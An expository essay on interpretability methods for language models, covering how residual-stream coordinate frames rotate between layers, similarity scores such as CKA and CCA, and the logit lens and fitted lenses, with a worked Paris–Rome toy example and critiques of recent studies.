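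Adding a third dimension to the Paris example shows how both can hold. Suppose the later layer makes the same quarter turn as before, but also writes +3 or −3 along the third axis, depending on something unrelated to the city, such as whether the sentence is a question. If both values are equally common, the late Paris states are (2,0,3) and (2,0,−3), which average to (2,0,0) because the new content cancels. The late Rome states likewise average to (0,2,0). A single quarter turn therefore predicts the concept directions perfectly. But each whole state has a squared length of 2² + 3² = 13, and the rotation accounts for only 4 of that, or 31%, while the new content accounts for the other 9.

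Oskin's two tests also differ in distance, since he tested the concepts across one layer at a time and the whole states across several. Each layer in between could add something to the states. The states also grew to 1.74 times their length between layers 8 and 11, and a rotation preserves length. Even if every state had kept its direction, that growth would have left about 18% of the late states' squared length unexplained, so it accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

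The share of the late state that is new is less certain. Oskin puts it at 64% for layers 8 to 11 and 81% for layers 1 to 6, and calls it complementary to the share that rotation captures. But 81% and the 33% for rotation add up to more than 100%, so they can't be fractions of the same total.

He also offers an explanation for the turning, which approximates a layer's write as a fixed matrix A times the incoming state. If A were symmetric, the layer would stretch the stream along fixed perpendicular axes without turning it, so any turning has to come from the antisymmetric part. In Oskin's models, the relative size of this part is 0.675 to 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix, so the layers are about as asymmetric as random matrices. To me this suggests that the drift doesn't need to serve a purpose. The frame turns because a layer's input and output weights are separate and nothing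 in training pushes their product towards symmetry.

Henry's result still disagrees with Oskin's. His average change per layer for GPT-2, a 12-layer model with the same width as Oskin's, corresponds to a turn of roughly 66°. Oskin's figure is for a whole set of concepts moving together, whereas Henry averages over single directions, each of which may move further on its own. The two also used different concepts, and Oskin trained his models himself. Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement, but neither author's data are enough to determine which do.

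### Fixed maps and linear layers

The matrix A can also show how much of a layer's work is predictable. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a second paper on 12-layer models, Oskin fitted one matrix per layer to predict the next hidden state from the current one, and tested it on held-out positions. He reports that this fixed map explains 74% of what a layer writes, and a rotation alone explains 63%.

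Both scores are square roots. Squaring them gives the share of variation as it is usually stated, about 55% and 40%. The formula is also lenient, because it compares only the directions of the predicted and actual writes and ignores any error in length. Still, over half of what a typical layer writes is the same linear function of its input, whatever the text is about. When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still gave the same next token in 92% of cases (the median over layers). The first layer is an exception to the near-rigid pattern, since the full map explained 35 percentage points more than the rotation there, compared with 11 in later layers.

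*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites findings of much closer alignment, with neighbouring layers matching almost perfectly under a linear map. The figure is higher largely because the map predicts the next hidden state, which is mostly a copy of the current one, rather than the write, which is what the layer adds. Suppose the write is a third as long as the state. Its squared length is then a ninth of the state's, so a map that misses 45% of the write's squared length misses only 5% of the state's. A near-perfect score for hidden states is therefore compatible with a mediocre one for writes, and is weak evidence about whether the coordinate frame has rotated between layers.

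### Larger models and growing lengths

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages to compute each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to the incoming hidden state changes the outgoing one. About 98% of its eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each of which describes a plane that the layer rotates as well as stretches. They take this as a sign that models process information by rotation at every depth. I think this is weak evidence, because a random matrix of the same size would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in such pairs.

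Their comparison across depth is more informative. They took the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and measured how much these overlap with the 64 directions in which the response appears. The overlap would be 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, the overlap rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They describe this as a shift from rotation-dominated early layers to near-symmetric late ones. But a low overlap doesn't have to mean rotation in Oskin's sense, because a layer that reads one set of directions and writes new content along another would also have a low overlap.

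The late layers themselves also don't seem to become symmetric. Because a layer only adds to the stream, its Jacobian contains the identity matrix. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, while the norm of the remainder fell with depth from 0.963 of the Jacobian's norm to 0.518. They also found that OLMo's middle and late layers were almost symmetric before training (0.95 and 0.98). Training lowered these values to 0.65 and 0.86, so the model learns the asymmetry.

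Growing hidden states probably explain part of the symmetry in late layers. Blocks respond mainly to the direction of their input, so a small change to a very long vector barely changes their output, and the identity term from the residual connection dominates. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found that when GPT-2 was given random tokens, its final hidden states were 110 times as long as the embeddings. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors that layers add to the residual stream become much smaller relative to it around the middle of the stack and stay small until the last few layers. A smaller relative addition limits how far a layer can turn the residual stream.

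That should make the frame turn more slowly in the later half of large models, but the only study that fitted rotations to several of them found that the size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth. Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, applied Procrustes to six instruction-tuned models that were writing code or translating. States moved most in the early and late layers and less in the middle third, and the part of the change that no rotation could explain was largest at the final layer. Poorly determined fits would also produce a constant rotation size, since they would all lie near √(2d). Oskin notes that Bhattacharya and Kolli raise this possibility. They present their results as descriptive regularities and make no causal claims.

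It is still unclear where in a large model concept directions drift most. The evidence on model size is also limited. Of these researchers, only Henry followed named concepts through many models, and he worked alone. Oskin did both 12-layer studies, and the first used only the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model.

### Turning directions or changing content

A concept's direction can also change when the coordinate frame stays fixed. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave language models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a direction at every layer by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers and nearly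 opposite in the later ones. The pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to someone else's left or right.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the concept. A simpler account is that early layers encode whether the statement is true and late layers encode the answer the model is about to give. When the Paris model is asked for the capitals of France and Italy, its last-layer states are (2,0) and (0,2), and the French state minus the Italian one is (2,−2). If the model is told to name the wrong capital, the states swap and the difference becomes (−2,2), the opposite direction. Paris is still (2,0) and Rome is still (0,2), so the frame hasn't moved.

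Henry's results have the same ambiguity, because he also compares averages over labelled sentences. At the start of a region, the difference between averages may reflect which words tend to appear in sentences about a concept such as certainty, and at the end it may reflect what those sentences mean. A low cosine between the two differences would then partly reflect a change of content. Oskin's shared rotation is better evidence that the frame itself turns, because a change in what one concept's sentences encode would not be expected to follow a rotation fitted to all hidden states. That evidence comes from much smaller models than most of those Henry used, though.

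## Similarity scores that ignore the choice of coordinates

Procrustes compares two layers by first finding the rotation that best aligns them. Other methods skip this step and check whether inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. For example, if prompts about Paris are close to prompts about Rome and far from computer code at both layer 5 and layer 25, the two layers arrange these inputs similarly. These methods only compare hidden states within the same layer, so the two layers don't need to share coordinates.

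### Centered kernel alignment

The most widely used score of this kind is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Start with the same matrices X and Y as in Procrustes, with one row for each of n inputs and each layer's average state subtracted. XXᵀ is then an n × n table of dot products between inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula avoids building the tables:

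CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and the score runs from 0 to 1. XXᵀ has one row per input, and rotating or reflecting a layer's states preserves every dot product in it, so CKA doesn't change. Belrose and colleagues also took the cosine between two matrices, but theirs had one row per coordinate, so rotating one layer would change their result. Multiplying all of a layer's states by the same number also leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it.

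In the Paris example, subtracting each layer's average turns the early states into (1,1) and (−1,−1) and the late ones into (1,−1) and (−1,1). At both layers, each state's dot product with itself is 2 and its dot product with the other state is −2. The two layers' tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is 1, while the cosine between the early and late Paris states is 0.

With only two inputs, however, CKA is always 1, because two points have only one distance between them. Adding a third prompt that favours neither city, with the state (0,0) at both layers, allows lower scores, but the quarter turn still scores 1. If the last layer instead put Rome directly opposite Paris, at (−2,0), CKA would be 0.95, so even a large change in the angle between the two cities barely lowers it.

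### Canonical correlation, nearest neighbours and plain cosine

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of coordinates at each of two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is an average of all the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance.

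For each input, nearest-neighbour measures list the closest other inputs at each layer and count how many appear in both lists. They depend only on which inputs are closest, so moving one input very far away changes little. Per-sample cosine, the measure used in the earlier sections, directly compares an input's state at one layer with its state at the other.

| Score | Unchanged if one layer rotates | Unchanged if single directions stretch | Value for Paris and Rome |
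|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | No | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | No | 1 |
| Per-sample cosine | No | No | 0 |

CCA ignores more changes of coordinates than the other scores do, which is also its weakness. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. In gpt-oss-120b, any two layers would typically get a perfect CCA score on fewer than 2,880 tokens.

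They also tested the scores on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was in 99.3% of cases with CKA, at most 15.1% with SVCCA, and 1.4% or 10.6% with CCA, depending on how the correlations were averaged. This is a strong argument for CKA in image networks. The case for preferring it in language models is weaker than its popularity suggests, because every score they tried on transformers passed the test, and a version of CCA was among the two best.

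### What the scores show across depth

The most consistent finding is that nearby layers are more alike than distant ones. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this with both linear CKA and per-sample cosine in models that fill in missing tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

In ordinary language models, the layers often fall into groups. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in two models and drew a boundary wherever a layer's scores with all the others differed sharply from the previous layer's. Qwen3-4B had several groups, including two large ones in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the layers except the first and last were similar to each other. This fits Garcia's finding that most neighbouring layers can replace each other in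 Llama-3.1-8B but none can in Qwen3-8B.

The uniform scores in Llama may be inflated because Goel and colleagues computed CKA from only 32 averaged vectors per layer. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so any two random sets have almost the same table of dot products. Two unrelated sets of 32 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.99. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary in fewer directions, but it could still make a model's layers look more alike than they are.

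Corrected versions of the score exist. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used a corrected version on about a thousand examples to compare a language model's states with those of image and protein models.

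Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared each layer of a small vision transformer with the last one using both CKA and cosine similarity, and found that the two scores followed the same trend. Because rotation changes cosine similarity but not CKA, they concluded that the layers share a coordinate frame, with little or no rotation between them. That seems to conflict with the rotation that Henry and Oskin measured in language models.

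I don't think this inference settles the matter. Cosine would fall with distance if the frame turned a little at each layer, and CKA would fall with distance if layers kept adding new content, so both could decline together even in a model that rotates its frame. It would be better to test whether the two scores have the same value for distant layers. Jiang and colleagues report that states in distant layers are almost orthogonal, which accumulated rotation would also produce.

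The two scores are not always interchangeable. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compresses language models by merging similar layers. It groups layers by cosine similarity by default, but uses CKA for models where cosine similarity doesn't give a usable grouping.

Older work on image networks also found groups of similar layers. Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times as deep and found that more than half of its layers resembled the last one. Classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving less than halfway through, so the later layers seemed to add little. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen and Raghu, 2022) traced such blocks in large networks to a small group of images with similar statistics, such as a shared background colour. These images dominated the geometry of every layer in the block. A network trained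 from different starting weights could have different dominant images, which its blocks would reflect.

### When a few directions decide the score

This sensitivity comes from how CKA weights each layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the layer's states vary along them. CKA compares every component of one layer with every component of the other and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. If two layers share a pair of components, and one has ten times the variance of the other in each layer, it therefore counts a hundred times as much.

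In language models, the imbalance can be far larger. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) studied four transformers and Mamba, a model without attention. Two components held 98% to 99.8% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers. If two layers shared two such components, with the same variances, and had nothing else in common, their CKA would still be above 0.999. SVCCA wouldn't help much, because those two components could be the only directions needed to explain 99% of the variance.

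The three-dimensional version of the Paris example shows how this can make CKA misleadingly low or high. Only the late layer uses the third axis, which marks questions. This difference lowers CKA between the two layers to 0.22, even though the city directions are related by an exact quarter turn. If both layers used the question axis and the late layer erased the city, CKA would be 0.98.

This problem is more serious in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that it takes only one or two components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but hundreds at every depth in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. High similarity between layers in the latter two models is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one or two directions.

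Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LastOPD* when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the hidden states of the larger Qwen3-4B. Before training, CKA between the two models' middle layers averaged 0.98, although the small model scored 24.5 on a mathematics test and the large one scored 82.9. The CKA scores were of little use for choosing which layers to pair, because many layers of the small model had the same few best matches in the large one.

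Removing a few coordinates with very large values moved the best matches closer to the same relative depth. But when the researchers trained the small model with layers paired by uncorrected CKA, its mathematics score peaked near 50 after 10 steps and collapsed by step 20, much as it had with layers paired by depth. Leaving the large coordinates out of the training objective didn't prevent the collapse either, so poor layer pairing was probably not the only cause.

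*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a similar remedy, removing the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is sensible, but the number five is a choice, and a high-variance direction needn't line up with any single coordinate. Reporting the score with and without the dominant directions would be more informative, since the difference shows how much they contribute.

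### Agreement on easy distinctions

A high score can also come from distinctions that almost any language model would make. Gabriel and colleagues gave their five models 200 short texts in ten categories, averaged the final-layer states in each category, and measured the distances between categories within each model. The rank order of these distances had an average correlation of 0.914 across models. But every model put source code and non-English text far from everything else. Without those two categories, the average correlation fell to 0.808.

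Shuffling the category labels within each model still gave 0.627 on average, because even random groups of texts differ in shallow ways, such as word length, that all the models encode. The 0.808 was higher than only 95.2% of the shuffled results, and Gabriel and colleagues treat it as marginal.

Comparing individual texts instead gave a much better baseline, because shuffling then produces correlations around zero. Without shuffling, the correlation was 0.64 at the final layer and 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the models. On average, a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models 32% of the time, about 50 times as often as expected by chance.

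These figures all compare different models, but two layers of one model could get an inflated score for the same reason. For example, both layers might separate code from prose but agree on little else. Measuring the layers on prose alone, and shuffling the inputs at one layer as a baseline, would show how much of the agreement comes from such easy distinctions.

### How far CKA can be trusted

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough published test. They copied an image network's states for 10,000 training images, moved one image's state far away in the copy, and compared the copy with the original. CKA fell sharply, although all the other states were identical. When they moved a whole class of images instead, CKA fell to about 0 at a much shorter distance. They chose the direction of this move so that a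 linear classifier could still sort the images in both versions with over 90% accuracy.

They then retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing its table of layer-by-layer CKA scores. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.5% after they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible, and 85.4% after they pushed it as low as possible. They also produced tables that looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond Adjacent Layers* that CKA captures functional equivalence.

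A score that can be manipulated on purpose may still be usable on networks nobody has manipulated. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they tested, and they recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes. Their experiments covered only image networks. The dominant directions in language models suggest that the underlying weakness matters there too, but the effects may not be equally large.

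*Contravariance Theory* shows that if two layers have high linear CKA, a rotation with rescaling (Procrustes) or a regularised linear regression can also match them well. The reverse doesn't hold, because two representations can contain the same essential features and still have low CKA if one of them has extra or rescaled features. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, provided the directions of interest are those with the most variance, since the Procrustes fit also depends mostly on these. Even then, the score only covers the inputs in the sample.

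### No match between directions

Even a perfectly reliable score wouldn't tell us which direction at layer 25 corresponds to a given direction at layer 5. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA, like any global similarity statistic, doesn't identify which features two representations share. CKA is useful because rotations don't change it, but for the same reason it can't show which rotation took place. In the Paris example, CKA is 1 with the quarter turn and would also be 1 if the intermediate layer already used the last layer's frame, but the logit lens would read the early Paris state correctly only in the second case.

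## The logit lens and what it assumes

Similarity scores leave open which direction at layer 25 corresponds to a given direction at layer 5. The logit lens gets around this question by assuming that every layer already uses the last layer's directions. It takes the model's own output step, the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, and applies it to an intermediate hidden state:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

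The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Researchers usually show the results in a grid of layers and token positions, with the top token in each cell.

The model's real output uses the same formula, but with h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. As Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens sets those later additions to zero. At the last layer there are none, so the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions that tell a model to avoid a word, checks this for every prompt. The check is worth copying because the formula appears in several versions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, leaves out the normalisation, and without it even the last layer doesn't match the model's output.

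This is why the lens decodes the early Paris state (0,2) as Rome with 88% probability. It omits the later write (2,−2), which raises the Paris logit by 2 and lowers the Rome logit by 2. The lens's prediction is wrong despite its high probability, and the error can't be detected from the lens output alone.

### What the lens first showed in GPT-2

The method comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which mostly looks at the largest GPT-2, a model with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later ones tended to give words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some of these phases were sometimes missing. One test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at earlier layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma (the abstract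 has "billion"). After the fragment "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked high even where it wasn't yet first.

nostalgebraist noticed that none of this had to work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and keep all the information, and the lens would then return garbage. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, which tends to keep content in the same directions, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. The first reason is stronger than the post makes it sound, since a layer has to write any rotation into the stream. But small changes can add up, as the later measurements of drift suggest.

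GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, so the lens returns roughly the input token when applied to h_0. nostalgebraist was puzzled that the lens almost never returned the input token after the first layer, since one might expect the input to fade gradually as the prediction takes shape. The lens's output already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Yet GPT-2 could still copy a rare word. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers, so the model must have kept it somewhere in the meantime.

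After comments from readers, nostalgebraist also tracked how later layers ranked the input token. It often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and "plasma" stayed especially high. In the post, nostalgebraist suggests that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but admits that "G" and "PT" should then have stayed higher than they did. Another possibility is that GPT-2 encodes the current token mostly along directions that the unembedding doesn't associate with it. The model could then copy the token well even though the lens showed only weak evidence of it.

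### Failures in other models

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on the GPT-Neo models, and tried running the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues report that this helped only partly. They could not get interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers, the reverse of what happened in GPT-2.

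Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found both kinds of reading when they applied the lens to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. On a passage about the Fourier transform, layers 0 to 6 mostly returned the input token, and layers 21 to 26 returned the next token or something close to it. In between, many positions gave unrelated strings like "AddTagHelper", a term from web programming. Over 1,000 passages, the change from input to output came around layer 17. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does, so sharing the matrix doesn't determine how long the input stays readable. The top token at layer 8 may therefore be a guess about the next word in one model and a leftover of the current word in another.

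The lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Such a large bias makes it hard to treat the readings as a belief that the model updates as it processes the text, because one could predict which tokens will gain probability at later layers.

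One cause of bias is that later writes need not average to zero. In the Paris example, the lens gives Rome 88% at the intermediate layer whatever the answer is. If the two answers are equally common, the model's final probabilities average 50% each, so the bias is about 0.63 bits. The average later write is (2,0). Adding it to both early states gives (2,2) for Paris and (0,0) for Rome. The lens then returns 50% for each city in both cases, which removes the bias, but its output still doesn't distinguish the two answers. A constant correction can't correct a difference in directions, so later methods also fit a matrix.

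### Missing content and misread content

The logit lens reads a layer correctly only if the layer encodes a prediction such as "the next token is Paris" along that token's read-out direction, and the rest of the hidden state has little effect on the differences between logits. If the right answer doesn't appear in the lens's output, either the model hasn't computed it yet or the layer encodes it along other directions.

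The lens can't distinguish these two cases. Suppose the intermediate layer in the Paris example had not computed the answer and held (0,2) for both countries. The lens would return Rome with 88% probability for both, just as it does when the layer holds (0,2) for Paris and (−2,0) for Rome. A probe would distinguish the two cases, because it can be trained to separate (0,2) from (−2,0) but not two identical states.

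A model may have already chosen a token while its lens curve is still flat. In a 28-layer model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* found that the forbidden word had a lens probability near zero in layers 0 to 21. From layer 22 on, the probability kept rising when the model broke the instruction, and fell after about layer 25 when it obeyed. The paper concludes that the model had not "decided" on any token before layer 22, and suggests that the instruction takes effect only after that. The curves fit this account, but they would look the same if the model had decided at layer 15 and only moved the result onto the read-out directions later.

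An experiment with ambiguous words suggests that a model can do a lot of processing before the lens detects it. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models the same word in two contexts, such as the bank of a river and a bank that holds money. At every layer, they compared the two hidden states by cosine and the two lens distributions by KL divergence. The hidden states differed most in the middle layers, whereas the lens distributions differed most in the last ones. Some of the late peak comes from how they selected word pairs, since they kept only those for which the model's final predictions differed clearly. This selection doesn't explain the middle peak, which shows that the two meanings were already far apart by then, although it doesn't show that the model had already chosen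 its next word.

Logit lens readings can also mislead about what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the lens correlational. A high rank shows that the hidden state points along a token's read-out direction, but testing whether later layers use it requires changing the state and observing the output.

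### When the answer first ranks top

Despite these problems, researchers often use a lens to find the layer at which an answer "appears". *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured how often the lens's top token in GPT-2 Small matched the actual next token in Wikipedia text. It matched 3.0% of the time at layer 0, 10.8% at layer 6, 29.5% at layer 9 and 39.0% at layer 11, the last layer.

For his 12-layer models, Oskin instead measured the layer from which the lens gives the model's own final choice and keeps giving it. The average was layer 9.2 (with layers numbered from 0 to 11), and at 39% of positions the lens settled on the final choice only at the last layer. These results may be compatible with Balogh's for GPT-2 Small, where accuracy rose by only 4.6 percentage points at the last layer, even though Oskin's seem to show the lens settling much later. If the last layer replaces one wrong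 token with another, Oskin's measure counts this as a change, while Balogh's accuracy stays the same.

The layer at which a predicted token first ranks top also depends on the type of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this using a lens with a learned correction, because they consider the plain one unreliable in early layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions first ranked top around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama. In three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 in Pythia, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12, presumably because the earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

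The early result for determiners may partly reflect default guesses. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language. If a layer's default guess is "the", the correct answer will appear to emerge early whenever it is "the". Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they recorded the last time a token reached the top instead of the first, which excludes guesses that lost the top rank and later regained it. But a default guess that was never displaced would still count as early. The results for facts are more convincing because answers such as "Paris" are rarely good default guesses.

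### Why content might lie off the read-out directions

Models benefit from keeping some content away from the read-out directions. After "The capital of France is", the model needs to represent France, but doing so along the read-out direction of "France" would make "France" more likely as the next word, and a later layer would have to remove it. Much of what a layer computes is also not a prediction of the next token, such as the grammatical role of a word or information that later positions will need.

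Oskin proposes a further reason, that attention's value vectors lie off the read-out directions so that predictions from different positions don't mix. Attention averages these vectors across several positions. For example, "of" is a likely next token after "capital". If the value vector from "capital" carried that prediction along the read-out direction of "of", the average would also make "of" more likely after "is", where it is wrong.

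He first measured the angle between the final logits and the logits of what each block adds to the residual stream, the same measure used for the residual stream itself. For attention blocks, the angle was between 75° and 96° at every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it was about 85° through most of the stack and fell to about 55° at the end.

A write at 90° to the model's final logits doesn't push towards them, but it could still push strongly towards other tokens. The measurement therefore doesn't quite support Oskin's description of writes near 90° as lying in a part of the space that the unembedding discards. For example, the early Paris state (0,2) has logits of 0 and 2, and the final logits are 2 and 0, so the angle between them is exactly 90°, yet the unembedding decodes this state as Rome.

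In a more direct experiment, Oskin rotated attention's value vectors towards the read-out directions in his five usable models and let attention average them as usual. He compared the increase in prediction error with that from random rotations of the same size. At 10°, rotating towards the read-out increased the error 64 times as much (38 to 82 times, depending on the model), and at 20° it increased it 84 times as much (71 to 107). When he removed the averaging, so that each position kept its own rotated value, the ratios dropped to 1.05 and 1.14. The extra error therefore seems to come from mixing positions.

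We can learn little from these ratios about how much the rotations harmed the models in absolute terms. A random 10° rotation may do almost no harm, so 64 times that harm could still be small. At 40° the ratio fell to 16, which Oskin attributes to the random rotation now doing serious damage. A similar effect could weaken the control without averaging. If removing the averaging already badly damages a model, both rotations might do about the same additional harm, whatever caused the original difference. It would help to know how well the models predict text without averaging, before any rotation.

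The explanation doesn't easily account for feed-forward blocks either. They don't mix positions, so they have no blur to avoid, but in layers 1 to 7 their writes are about as far in angle from the final prediction as attention's (84.5° versus 84.9°). Oskin answers that both kinds of block use a shared workspace, and that feed-forward blocks write away from the read-out directions because the content they build on already lies away from them. This is plausible, but the rotation experiment doesn't test it.

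Lys and colleagues see the distance from the output as closer to a defect. The residual stream starts out as the current token, but the model is trained to predict the next one, so they argue that leftovers of the current token interfere with the prediction. When they trained small models (150 million parameters) that could learn to scale down the carried stream, accuracy on four collections of text rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The gains are small, but they suggest that some of what the stream carries is unhelpful. This account is compatible with Oskin's, because leftovers of the input token would not explain the middle layers whose states decode to neither the input nor the output.

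All five of Oskin's models share one small design and one training corpus, and he describes the insulation account as an inference from the measurement. The experiment is good evidence that these models depend on attention's values staying off the read-out directions. It is weaker evidence that training kept them off for that reason, since a model can come to depend on an arrangement that arose by accident. It is also an open question whether the account holds for models a hundred times larger, though the test needs only a model's weights, so someone could run it on any of the larger open models.

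### How researchers use the lens now

The logit lens remains popular mainly because it requires no training. It works on any ordinary transformer whose weights are available, and its output is a list of words. Scott and colleagues used the plain version on models with 12, 28 and 64 layers, although they acknowledge that it is brittle on some models. They supplemented it with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

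A common precaution is to look only at late layers. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied models that convert words from one writing system to another, such as from Malayalam to Devanagari. They applied the lens only to the last ten layers, where its output was coherent, and counted a reading only if the top token had a probability above 0.1. Pieces of the target word in Latin letters often appeared before the model produced the target script. These pieces matched the syllables of the right word, which a general bias towards Latin letters wouldn't explain. Because the study left out earlier layers, it can't show where in the stack the Latin form first arises.

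The lens can also show only what a token can express. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrated their finding with the older Llama-2-13B because its vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters. Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into bytes, so the lens returns fragments that are hard to read.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the lens to find when a model commits to an answer, and calls it a conservative estimator because other methods agree with it. As a further check, the researchers removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states at four depths. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in late layers. That late peak only weakly supports the lens. The unembedding reads this same direction, so removing it just before the output would lower the answer's logit in any model.

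It is fair to call the logit lens "conservative" when it misses an answer that is present along other directions, but not when it ranks the input token or a default guess first. A simple control would catch many of these latter cases by tracking the same token on prompts where it is not the answer, such as "Rome" on prompts about France.

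## The tuned lens and other fitted maps

The logit lens decodes every layer's hidden states as if they were in the last layer's frame. When a layer uses a different frame, researchers can try to learn the conversion from examples. They run the model on a large amount of text, record the layer's hidden states, and fit a function that predicts the last hidden state or the model's final output from them. The function is usually a matrix and an offset, because a more flexible one could do the computation of the layers it skips. A matrix can also do some of that computation, so it is hard to tell how much of a good fit comes from converting between frames.

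### Least-squares maps

The simplest fitted map is a linear regression. It finds the matrix A and offset b that minimise the average of

‖A h_ℓ + b − h_L‖²

where h_ℓ and h_L are the hidden states of layer ℓ and of the last layer at the same position. The best matrix has a formula:

A = C_(Lℓ) C_ℓ⁻¹

Here C_ℓ is the covariance matrix of layer ℓ, and C_(Lℓ) contains the covariance of every last-layer coordinate with every coordinate at layer ℓ. The offset makes the average of the mapped vectors equal the average at the last layer. Procrustes minimises the same kind of error but allows only rotations and reflections, whereas regression can also stretch directions or drop them. Din, Karidi and colleagues proposed linear maps of this kind as shortcuts past a transformer's remaining layers in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023).

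In the Paris example, the quarter turn that Procrustes found works without an offset, and the unembedding then gives the right city both times.

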